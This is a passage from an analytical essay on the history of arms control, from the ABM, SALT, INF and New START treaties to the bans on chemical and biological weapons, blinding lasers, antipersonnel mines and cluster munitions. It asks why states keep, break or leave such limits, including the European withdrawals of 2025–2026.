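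By the autumn Laird and Packard doubted that Congress would fund the full system soon. They began to favour a strict treaty, since it would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed very low limits, and Moscow accepted the idea at once. After a Senate debate that summer, it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended missile fields, and the Defense Department regretted the offer. It pressed for four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later fell back to two for one, and Nixon finally settled for equal numbers.

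The department's view of how much the United States was sacrificing therefore changed with the votes in Congress, though the weapon was the same. The votes were also a good guide to how much the country gave up under the treaty, since it opened its one remaining site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it the next year.

The best-known breach was the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983. According to later Soviet accounts, the forbidden inland site was chosen because a lawful one would have meant building on permafrost much further north, at far greater expense. If that is right, the Soviet government broke a major treaty to save money on construction, which fits a self-interest explanation but has little to do with military advantage. The savings were not worth the years of trouble that followed.

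Limits on missile defence became a greater disadvantage to the United States at the end of the 1990s. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. The next month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make it national policy to deploy a defence against limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. The ABM Treaty's ban on defending the whole country had required the United States to give up almost nothing in 1976, but it now blocked a defence that nearly every senator wanted.

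The gain from the treaty was also shrinking. During the Cold War, the strongest reason to forgo missile defence was that Moscow would respond by building more missiles. By 1999 Russia was struggling to replace the missiles it was retiring. In the notation used earlier, T − C had grown and C − R had fallen, and each change makes a limit harder to keep.

President Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit a small system. Russia refused, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision to his successor. George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Russia responded mildly. It called Bush's decision a mistake, and three weeks before the withdrawal took effect it signed a new treaty with the United States to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia did renounce START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned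 multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

American officials who expected little punishment were therefore right in the short run, though punishment may have come later. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, since work on gliding warheads began in Soviet times.

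Domestic politics also mattered. Many Republicans had wanted to leave the treaty since the 1980s, when it constrained Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and nobody was worried about North Korean missiles. The new threat explains why both parties came to want a missile defence, but the change of president better explains why Clinton tried to amend the treaty and Bush left it.

### Counting launchers and ignoring warheads

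The SALT I interim agreement left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States could accept the smaller number partly because the agreement did not cover bombers or multiple warheads. A missile with multiple warheads can strike several targets from one silo, and the United States was several years ahead in this technology.

By the mid-1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles, which raised their total from 550 warheads to 1,650 without adding a launcher. It was also fitting 31 submarines with 16 missiles each, and each missile typically carried about ten warheads, for nearly 5,000 more. The Soviets began putting multiple warheads on their own, larger missiles in the middle of the decade. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the competition moved to something the negotiators had not limited, in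 this case the number of warheads on each missile.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, quotes Schelling's complaint in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" by haggling over numbers while weapons technology advanced rapidly. Cameron thinks the lack of limits on technology served a purpose. Improvements to the American arsenal persuaded sceptics at home that the country could still defend its interests, and reassured allies who relied on American nuclear protection. On this account, the freedom to improve weapons helped make a freeze on launchers politically acceptable.

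Leaving multiple warheads unlimited was not obviously in America's interest. Within a decade, large Soviet missiles with many accurate warheads threatened American silos. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which missiles carried multiple warheads. A government can misjudge the value of a limit, including how much the lack of one will harm it.

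SALT II was meant to repair the omission with a separate ceiling for missiles with multiple warheads. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because President Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan had called it fatally flawed, yet as president he promised not to undercut it if Moscow showed the same restraint. In 1985 he ordered the navy to disable an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a ceiling. He kept roughly to the limits until November 1986, when the air force exceeded them by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

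For several of the tensest years of the Cold War, two hostile governments mostly observed a treaty that neither was legally obliged to keep. Neither gave up much. The submarines the Americans gave up were ageing, and the Soviets never made the cut from about 2,500 launchers and bombers to 2,250. Washington also accused Moscow of encrypting missile test data and of testing a forbidden new type of missile. But supporters of the policy in Washington argued that Soviet production lines were open and could outpace American ones if the limits ended. Each side could also stop observing the limits as soon as the other did. Under the game-theory account, restraint is likely when the sacrifice is modest, the alternative is bad and retaliation is quick, and these conditions did not require a formal treaty.

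### Intermediate-range missiles and Russia's neighbours

Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington under the INF Treaty, but geography made up for the difference. The American missiles in Western Europe could hit the Soviet Union, some within about ten minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles threatened America's allies but could not reach the continental United States. By giving up the larger force, Mikhail Gorbachev removed a threat to his own country.

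Twenty years later the same geography made the treaty a burden for Moscow. The treaty bound only the United States and the successor states of the Soviet Union. By the 2000s China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all had missiles in the banned range, and many of these could reach Russian territory. The United States had oceans on either side and a large navy, whose cruise missiles the treaty did not restrict. Although the treaty's terms were unchanged, the disadvantage of complying had grown much more for Moscow than for Washington.

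Russian leaders complained about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before they are known to have done anything about it. At a security conference in Munich in February 2007, Putin listed countries that had missiles the treaty denied to Russia and the United States. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that his Russian counterpart told him privately that Russia wanted to leave the treaty and deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That October, Russia and the United States invited all other countries to join. China had a strong reason to decline. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty had China been a member.

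The United States says that Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. It made the accusation public in 2014, and by 2017 it said that Russia had started to deploy the missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States published little of its evidence, but its NATO allies endorsed the finding in 2018.

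The argument about China and Russia's other neighbours probably explains why Moscow wanted to be rid of the limit. Moscow complained before the alleged tests, at least once in private. The deployments fit this explanation less well. Press reports in 2019 placed one unit at Shuya, north-east of Moscow. A missile with the range that outsiders attribute to the 9M729 could strike much of Europe from there but could not reach China. Threats from Asia may have been the reason for some of the missiles and an excuse for others.

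Nor does concern about China explain why Russia violated the treaty secretly instead of withdrawing. Lawful withdrawal would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe, and Russia would have taken the blame. A secret violation let Russia build missiles while the United States remained bound. Violations had also become harder to detect because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia six years after the first alleged test.

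The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile. Here too, China had been part of the argument for some time. John Bolton, national security adviser when Washington gave notice, had argued in 2011 that the treaty should either be expanded to include countries such as China or be abandoned. It is hard to say whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied.

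### New START

New START required the United States, but not Russia, to cut its deployed missiles and bombers. When the treaty entered into force in February 2011, the United States had 882 and Russia had 521, against a cap of 700. The United States found the cuts awkward to plan. Lewis (2010), in *Is 720 the new 700?*, noticed that the missiles and bombers in the first plan, announced by the defence secretary, could total 720, which was 20 above the cap. He inferred that the United States would eliminate 30 missile silos and close four launch tubes on every submarine.

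Russia was also already below the warhead cap, with 1,537, but its count rose to nearly 1,800 in 2016 and then fell to 1,444 by February 2018, when the caps took effect. Some of the fall came from retiring old missiles, but the timing suggests that Russia adjusted its forces to meet the deadline. The treaty may therefore have required more of Russia than its initial count implies.

In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. According to *Gatilov* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow cited American violations and changed circumstances, including Ukrainian attacks on its strategic bomber bases that it said NATO specialists had assisted. It promised to respect the caps and to keep announcing missile launches in advance, but it would not let American inspectors in. Because Ukraine was attacking the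 bases that inspectors would have visited, the theory of inspection costs would predict that Russia would refuse inspections but keep the caps. Moscow also wanted to punish Washington for arming Ukraine.

### After the caps expired

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for one more year after the treaty ended. Trump called it a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi that week. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

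The United States objected partly to what the treaty omitted. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". He also told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, RFE/RL reported. China has more than 600 warheads and is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. Russia had made much the same argument about intermediate-range missiles, since in each case a country outside the treaty increased the disadvantages of restraint for a country inside it. Trump was less firm, telling an interviewer in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese.

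China replied in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Its position is understandable because it has far fewer warheads than either of them. A cap at today's levels would lock in China's inferiority, and an equal cap would either require enormous American and Russian cuts or allow China to build thousands of warheads.

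Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way summit between their countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement contained no limits and no steps towards any. That morning Trump had said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his, which he said was hard for him to do. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That may be a concession, or he may have left it out of a short speech.

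Moscow played down the result. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin conceded the text set no ambitious goals. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or with Washington and Beijing (Interfax, *Ryabkov sees no grounds for an early resumption of dialogue on nuclear arms*). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), pointed out that the five established nuclear powers had made a stronger statement in 2022 and that their dialogue since 2010 had produced no tangible results.

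Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests a more modest limit, with the American, Russian and Chinese presidents each pledging to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. By his count the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, though the American and Russian figures date from September 2022. No country would have to dismantle anything, and the pledge would bind them only if their forces kept growing. Satellites could check compliance. Lewis concedes that the pledge would cap launchers and not warheads, so countries could still add warheads to each missile, as they could under SALT I.

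The two countries stopped exchanging data in 2023, so it is hard to establish whether either has exceeded the old caps. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. The State Department told Congress in early 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that in March 2026 Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines (published in Russian translation in Topwar's *Russia's nuclear arsenal in 2026*).

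Those two figures add up to 1,596, and the treaty would have counted one more for each deployed bomber. Taken at face value, the total puts Russia slightly over the cap. But the researchers have to assume how many warheads each missile carries, and the treaty would not have counted submarines under repair, so the excess is too small to prove that Russia was over the cap. A large build-up would be stronger evidence, but nobody has reported one.

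DiNanno said in February that the United States kept stored warheads it could deploy if the president ordered it. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, who had an incentive to accuse Washington of exceeding the old limits, told Sputnik that the United States was not yet officially discussing an increase (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). As of December 2026, both countries seem to have stayed at or near the old limits for ten months without a treaty. This is weak evidence of restraint, because loading extra warheads takes time and Russia's modernisation programme is behind schedule.

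### Is arms control available only when nobody needs it?

The strategist Colin Gray, who argued in a 1992 book that arms control must fail, thought this whole record was predictable. Friendly states could easily agree on limits, he argued, but have no reason to. States that might fight each other do need arms control, in his view, but the hostility that creates the need also prevents them from agreeing on anything useful.

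Trachtenberg (2025), a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, applies the paradox to China and Russia in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France. In his view, Moscow and Beijing want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve, so they have no interest in what Americans call stability. He favours talking to them but not negotiating. His main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that leaving their cities undefended would persuade the Soviets to build fewer missiles, but the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came afterwards. He adds that Moscow cheated repeatedly.

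Several of the agreements fit the view that states accept limits out of self-interest. SALT I was easy to sign because it limited little. The deepest cuts came in 1987 and 1991, when Gorbachev was winding down the rivalry, and Washington and Moscow signed New START when relations had improved again. The remaining limits ended as relations worsened after 2014.

But Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow only weeks after he had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The treaty lasted thirty years, including some when relations were very bad. The observance of SALT II is even harder to reconcile with Gray's argument, since it coincided with the war in Afghanistan and the collapse of other talks. Trachtenberg's point about the Soviet build-up also proves less than he suggests. The ABM Treaty limited defences, and apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar both sides largely kept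 that limit. SALT I covered missiles but did not restrict multiple warheads, and the United States had taken advantage of that first. The build-up shows that American hopes were too high. As for cheating, the INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, and Russia is thought to have tested a replacement only some twenty years later.

Cameron gives one reason enemies can sometimes agree. In the 1960s and 1970s, neither superpower wanted West Germany or a string of newly independent states to acquire the bomb, and both were having trouble with restless allies. Though they competed with each other, they shared an interest in staying ahead of everyone else. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger if China and Russia now share no such interest with the United States, but that has to be shown for particular weapons and cannot be inferred from their rivalry.

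The paradox also becomes circular if every successful agreement counts as one that nobody needed. To avoid this, one has to judge the need by how hostile relations were beforehand. The evidence then supports a weaker claim, that deep limits are harder to get when hostility is high, and even that need not always hold. Hostility increases the drawbacks of restraint, because a forbidden weapon becomes more useful and cheating more dangerous, but it also makes an arms race worse and so an agreement more valuable. Gray assumed that the drawbacks would always grow faster than the benefits. After the Cuban missile crisis the benefits seem to have grown faster, and the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere within a year.

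Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty is another answer to Gray. He says people pursue arms control for three reasons: to shrink arsenals and the interests that benefit from them, to remove weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and to gain an edge over a dangerous rival. In his view, the agreements that succeeded served more than one of these purposes, so the signatories, and the factions inside each government, did not have to share a goal.

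The officials who thought missile defence destabilising got strict limits straight away. Laird and his allies got one working base, freedom to continue research, and a withdrawal clause that the Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. They accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating in exchange for being allowed to test. By the 1980s campaigners for disarmament also supported the treaty, because they thought deep cuts in missiles would be possible only if neither side had defences.

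This account explains how hostile governments reached an agreement and why the agreement kept its supporters for so long. But it rests mainly on one treaty, which Maurer chose as an example of success. The compromise also had the drawback that officials who saw the limit as temporary insisted in 1972 on a right to withdraw, which Bush used in 2001.

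## Bans on kinds of weapon: gas, germs, lasers, mines and cluster munitions

Most of the naval and nuclear treaties capped weapons that their members kept. Governments have also banned whole kinds of weapon, some much more useful to armies than others. If states keep light limits and escape burdensome ones, the bans on weapons armies could easily do without should have lasted best. As with other limits, testing this requires evidence of a weapon's value from before the ban held or failed.

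### Gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This seemed to require no sacrifice, since nobody had such a shell in service. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed the declaration, arguing that delegates who banned an untested weapon were voting in ignorance. The United States never signed it.

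By 1915 the war in the west had settled into trenches and the German army was short of shells. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, it released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders. German officials could argue that the ban on gas projectiles did not cover cylinders. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army in France, had warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and that the prevailing wind would favour the Allies. The high command treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves ready when the French line broke. Britain retaliated with gas at Loos five months later.

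The 1899 Hague declaration on gas had seemed a minor restriction only because nobody knew how useful gas would be in war. By the end of the First World War, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 percent of the military dead, and armies had learned to protect themselves with masks.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia in 1935, and Iraq broke it against Iran in the 1980s. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. In each case the attacker had little reason to fear retaliation in kind.

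Armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although the main powers had large stocks. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason. Britain was willing to break the ban. In June 1940 the head of its army, General John Dill, proposed using gas against a German landing, and Britain prepared to do so. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would help Britain. Their planners replied that it would slow the Allied advance in France, would not decide the war, and would bring retaliation on British cities. Churchill reluctantly gave up the idea. Only Germany had nerve agents, and the Allies did not know they existed, but in 1943 one of Germany's leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too.

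Gas was also less useful than it had been in the trenches. It hampers an attacker, who has to cross contaminated ground in masks, and the German army still moved many of its supplies with horses, which were vulnerable to gas.

Moral restraint cannot explain why Nazi Germany, which was murdering civilians with gas by the million, did not use it on soldiers. The norm may have worked less directly, since public revulsion after 1918 made many armies reluctant to plan for gas, and few were ready to fight with it in 1939. The Pacific war provides better evidence for a norm. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and in May General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, suggested using gas against Japanese holdouts. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it kept Roosevelt's 1943 promise not to use gas first. The war ended before anyone had to decide whether to keep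 that promise in an invasion of Japan.

### Destroying the stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the possession and use of chemical weapons, and members accept inspections of military sites and chemical plants. Members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

Most of that destruction was a smaller military sacrifice than the tonnage suggests. Congress ordered the army to destroy its old chemical stocks in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Both could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Both missed the convention's final deadline of 2012, largely because destroying the agents safely was slow and expensive. The management view predicts this kind of lapse.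 Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished. The next year Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy in England with an undeclared nerve agent.

Syria valued its chemical weapons much more. In July 2012 its foreign ministry said it would use them only against outside aggression, which suggests it saw them as a deterrent, chiefly to Israel. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the convention within two months and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and international investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on several towns in 2017 and 2018. After President Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors had more than 100 suspected sites to investigate that his government had not declared.

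The enforcement view explains Syria's behavior well. The government accepted a burdensome limit when it faced an immediate threat of force. After the threat had receded, it broke the limit by using chemical weapons against opponents who had none. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018, but too lightly to endanger the government.

### Germs

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Officials who reviewed the American programme that year thought germ weapons were too slow and too dependent on the weather to be reliable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack. They also worried that if the United States developed germ weapons further, poorer states would learn to make them and gain a cheap means of mass killing. Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep an offensive option.

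American officials may have underestimated germ weapons. Field trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people over very large areas. But Nixon's government considered the weapons dispensable, and said so before it knew what the Soviet Union would do, which is what matters for testing the claim.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they did not expect to lose much if someone cheated.

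The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and within about two years it had set up a network of nominally civilian laboratories to expand its secret germ-weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

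Both governments had nuclear weapons, so it is puzzling that only one of them saw the ban as a small sacrifice. They seem to have disagreed about how useful biology would become for making weapons. Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that the new field of genetic engineering would produce far better weapons, and that the country had fallen behind in it. Military funding gave the scientists a way to catch up. Many of them also did not believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick.

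The terms of the ban also made cheating tempting. In the earlier notation, k was very large, since about fifteen years passed between the start of the expanded programme and Pasechnik's defection. Moscow had little to lose from exposure, because the United States had already given up its own weapons under Nixon and was unlikely to rebuild them.

This explanation fits the claim, but it rests heavily on what defectors and former officials said afterwards. Documents from 1969 record the American assessment. There is much less evidence of how highly Soviet leaders valued germ weapons when they signed, and inferring it from the size of the programme they then built would be circular.

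In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying that inspections would not catch cheats and would put its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this difficulty for biotechnology, which has many uses and looks much the same in civilian and military use.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol does not cover laser rangefinders, laser-guided bombs or lasers that attack an enemy's sensors, even if these blind someone by accident. Lasers that only dazzle also remain lawful.

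Armies gave up very little when blinding lasers were banned. The lasers need a clear line of sight and can disable only a few people at a time, whereas a rifle or a mortar can disable people in worse conditions. Armies with many pilots and gunners also had reason to fear that others would use the lasers against them. A Chinese company had begun to market a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant for use against optical sights but could also have blinded the soldiers behind them. The Pentagon at first opposed a ban because it feared losing other lasers. It dropped its objections once the draft protected those, and the army cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

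No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon. The ban may be part of the reason, but it is hard to say how much it mattered, because few armies had shown much interest in them. The 1899 declaration against gas also covered a weapon that no army yet relied on. It collapsed because gas turned out to offer a possible way past the trenches, and blinding lasers have not offered a similar advantage.

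### Mines and cluster munitions

Mines and cluster munitions are a clearer test, because the treaties' text has stayed the same while the danger to some of their members has grown. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer them. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and they cannot exempt themselves from any clause. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 imposes similar duties for bombs and shells that scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode at first and then kill people years later.

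People disagreed from the start about how useful antipersonnel mines were. In 1996 a study of 26 conflicts by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was then campaigning for a ban, found that the mines had rarely made much difference to the result. The United States thought it needed them to defend South Korea and did not join the ban.

Most of the states that expected to fight near their own borders also never joined the mine ban treaty, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual report of the campaigners against mines and cluster munitions, notes that India, Pakistan, Iran, South Korea, Egypt and Cuba told the United Nations that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had special security needs. Egypt complains that the treaty neglects the legitimate use of mines to protect borders,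 according to a statement reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

The cluster convention has only 112 members. Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, the United States and China are among the states that never joined. This is another example of the selection effect, and it fits the claim that states refuse limits they expect to be burdensome.

No state left the mine treaty or the cluster munitions convention before 2025. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention that March, and five states had left the mine treaty by February 2026.

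| State | Weapon | Formal notice | Exit took effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Russia uses them, and Lithuania needs every available means of defence |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Greater threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | More freedom to prepare, though no immediate military threat |
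| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Same as the Baltic states |

The three Baltic states had joined the mine treaty between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, when a war with Russia seemed unlikely. According to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*, Lithuania's defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter when every country keeps them, and that Russia did not. Lithuania's parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave the cluster convention.

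### Who left and who stayed

The mine treaty had 166 members in 2025, and geography separates those that left from those that stayed almost perfectly.

| Members in 2025 | Number | Left | Tried to suspend the treaty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a land border with Russia | 8 | 5 | 1 (Ukraine) | 2 (Norway, Belarus) |
| All others | 158 | 0 | 0 | 158 |

Belarus is Russia's ally, so Norway is the only exception. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention and said that states must uphold such bans even though Europe had become more dangerous, according to Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Norway may need mines less than Finland does, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and in the Arctic, while Finland's is about 1,300 kilometres long. But Norway hosted the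 final negotiations on the mine treaty and the signing of the cluster convention, so its politicians would find it embarrassing to leave either.

Some of the 158 other members have dangerous neighbours. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their disputed border, where the two armies soon fought for four days. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British mine expert who examined photographs of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. If he is right, Cambodia secretly broke the treaty when it expected to fight.

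The record so far supports the self-interest explanation, but earlier statements by the armies of the departing states do not. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical or necessary capability. In January 2024, almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander said that more modern weapons could do the job better, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie down too many soldiers. In December 2024 the commander of the Estonian forces told a parliamentary committee that Estonia could achieve its military objectives without leaving, but three months later his defence minister recommended that it leave.

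By these assessments the sacrifice was small. One possible explanation for the withdrawals is that the assessments were out of date or too cautious. A commander who has no mines has reason to defend plans made without them, and the Estonian general said only that there was no need to leave at that point. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and Finland to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Plans on this scale suggest that officials now consider mines useful, but they are weak evidence of what officials believed before deciding to leave.

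The benefits of membership had also always been small for these states. Russia never joined, so it would not hold back in return. The treaty mainly offered them a good reputation and a way to contribute to a worldwide rule that protects civilians. Once a government fears invasion, a modest military sacrifice can outweigh these benefits.

Leaving also had few consequences. At least 22 members expressed concern, but ICBL-CMC calls the public reaction of other members "relatively muted", and no one punished the departing states. A commitment can also lapse quickly. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement at the United Nations that reaffirmed their support for the treaty, and less than six months later its prime minister announced preparations to leave.

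A clause meant to strengthen the two treaties may have hastened the exits. If a member is at war when its six months' notice expires, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends, as Lex International (2024) explains for the cluster convention. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime. So a government that thinks it might need mines in a future war has to leave while still at peace, and Finland did so while admitting that it faced no immediate threat.

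### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the mine treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that it had joined the treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion was therefore a fundamental change of circumstances. Its foreign ministry also said that Russia's mass use of mines gave Russia an advantage.

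Ukraine's legal argument for suspending the mine ban treaty is weak. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and its members promise to keep it "under any circumstances". ICBL-CMC points out that Ukraine knew when it joined that the ban applied in every war, whoever started it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Switzerland objected, and that in December 2025 the members agreed at their annual meeting that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine did not attend the meeting.

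By the definitions used here, Ukraine's use of antipersonnel mines is an open violation, though Ukraine claims a legal basis for it. The campaigners' report for 2026 found that Ukraine was making and using the mines, including some that it 3D-printed or dropped from drones. Of all the members, Ukraine had the strongest military reason to break the ban, and it was fighting an enemy that had never accepted it. But Ukraine had also missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, well before Russia attacked. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and still holds mines. These failures to destroy stockpiles on time look more like neglect than calculation.

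Lebanon, by contrast, joined the mine treaty in 2026 in the middle of a conflict. Campaigners take this as proof that a state under attack can still choose the ban. But the Lebanese army may also have seen little use for mines against Israeli aircraft, so the case is hard to interpret without the army's internal assessments.

### Did stigma restrain outsiders?

Supporters of the bans reply that the treaties made the weapons shameful, and that this restrained even governments that never joined. If they are right, counting members and withdrawals misses much of the treaties' effect.

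There is some evidence that the mine ban treaty has influenced states that have not joined it. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and ICBL-CMC counts as many as 40 that have stopped, including four non-members: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. In 2024, 173 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, at least nine more than its membership at the time, and only Russia voted against. The American record is the strongest evidence. Abramson notes that from the 1990s until 2024 the United States did not export the mines, made no new ones, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

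In the border fighting of July 2025, Cambodia denied laying mines, which it had promised never to use. Thailand, which has not joined the convention on cluster munitions, appeared to admit using them, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Cambodia's denial suggests that a treaty member expects some consequences for breaking a ban openly, though it does not show that Cambodia kept the ban.

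However, the outsiders' restraint began before the treaty, which weakens the argument. Egypt says it stopped making and exporting mines in the 1980s, before there was a campaign to ban them. The United States stopped exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty. The treaty cannot have caused either decision, though the campaign may have helped to keep the American policy in place. American commanders also had aircraft and guided weapons that could do much of what mines do, and outside Korea they seldom had a long front to defend, so restraint was probably easy for them for most of that period.

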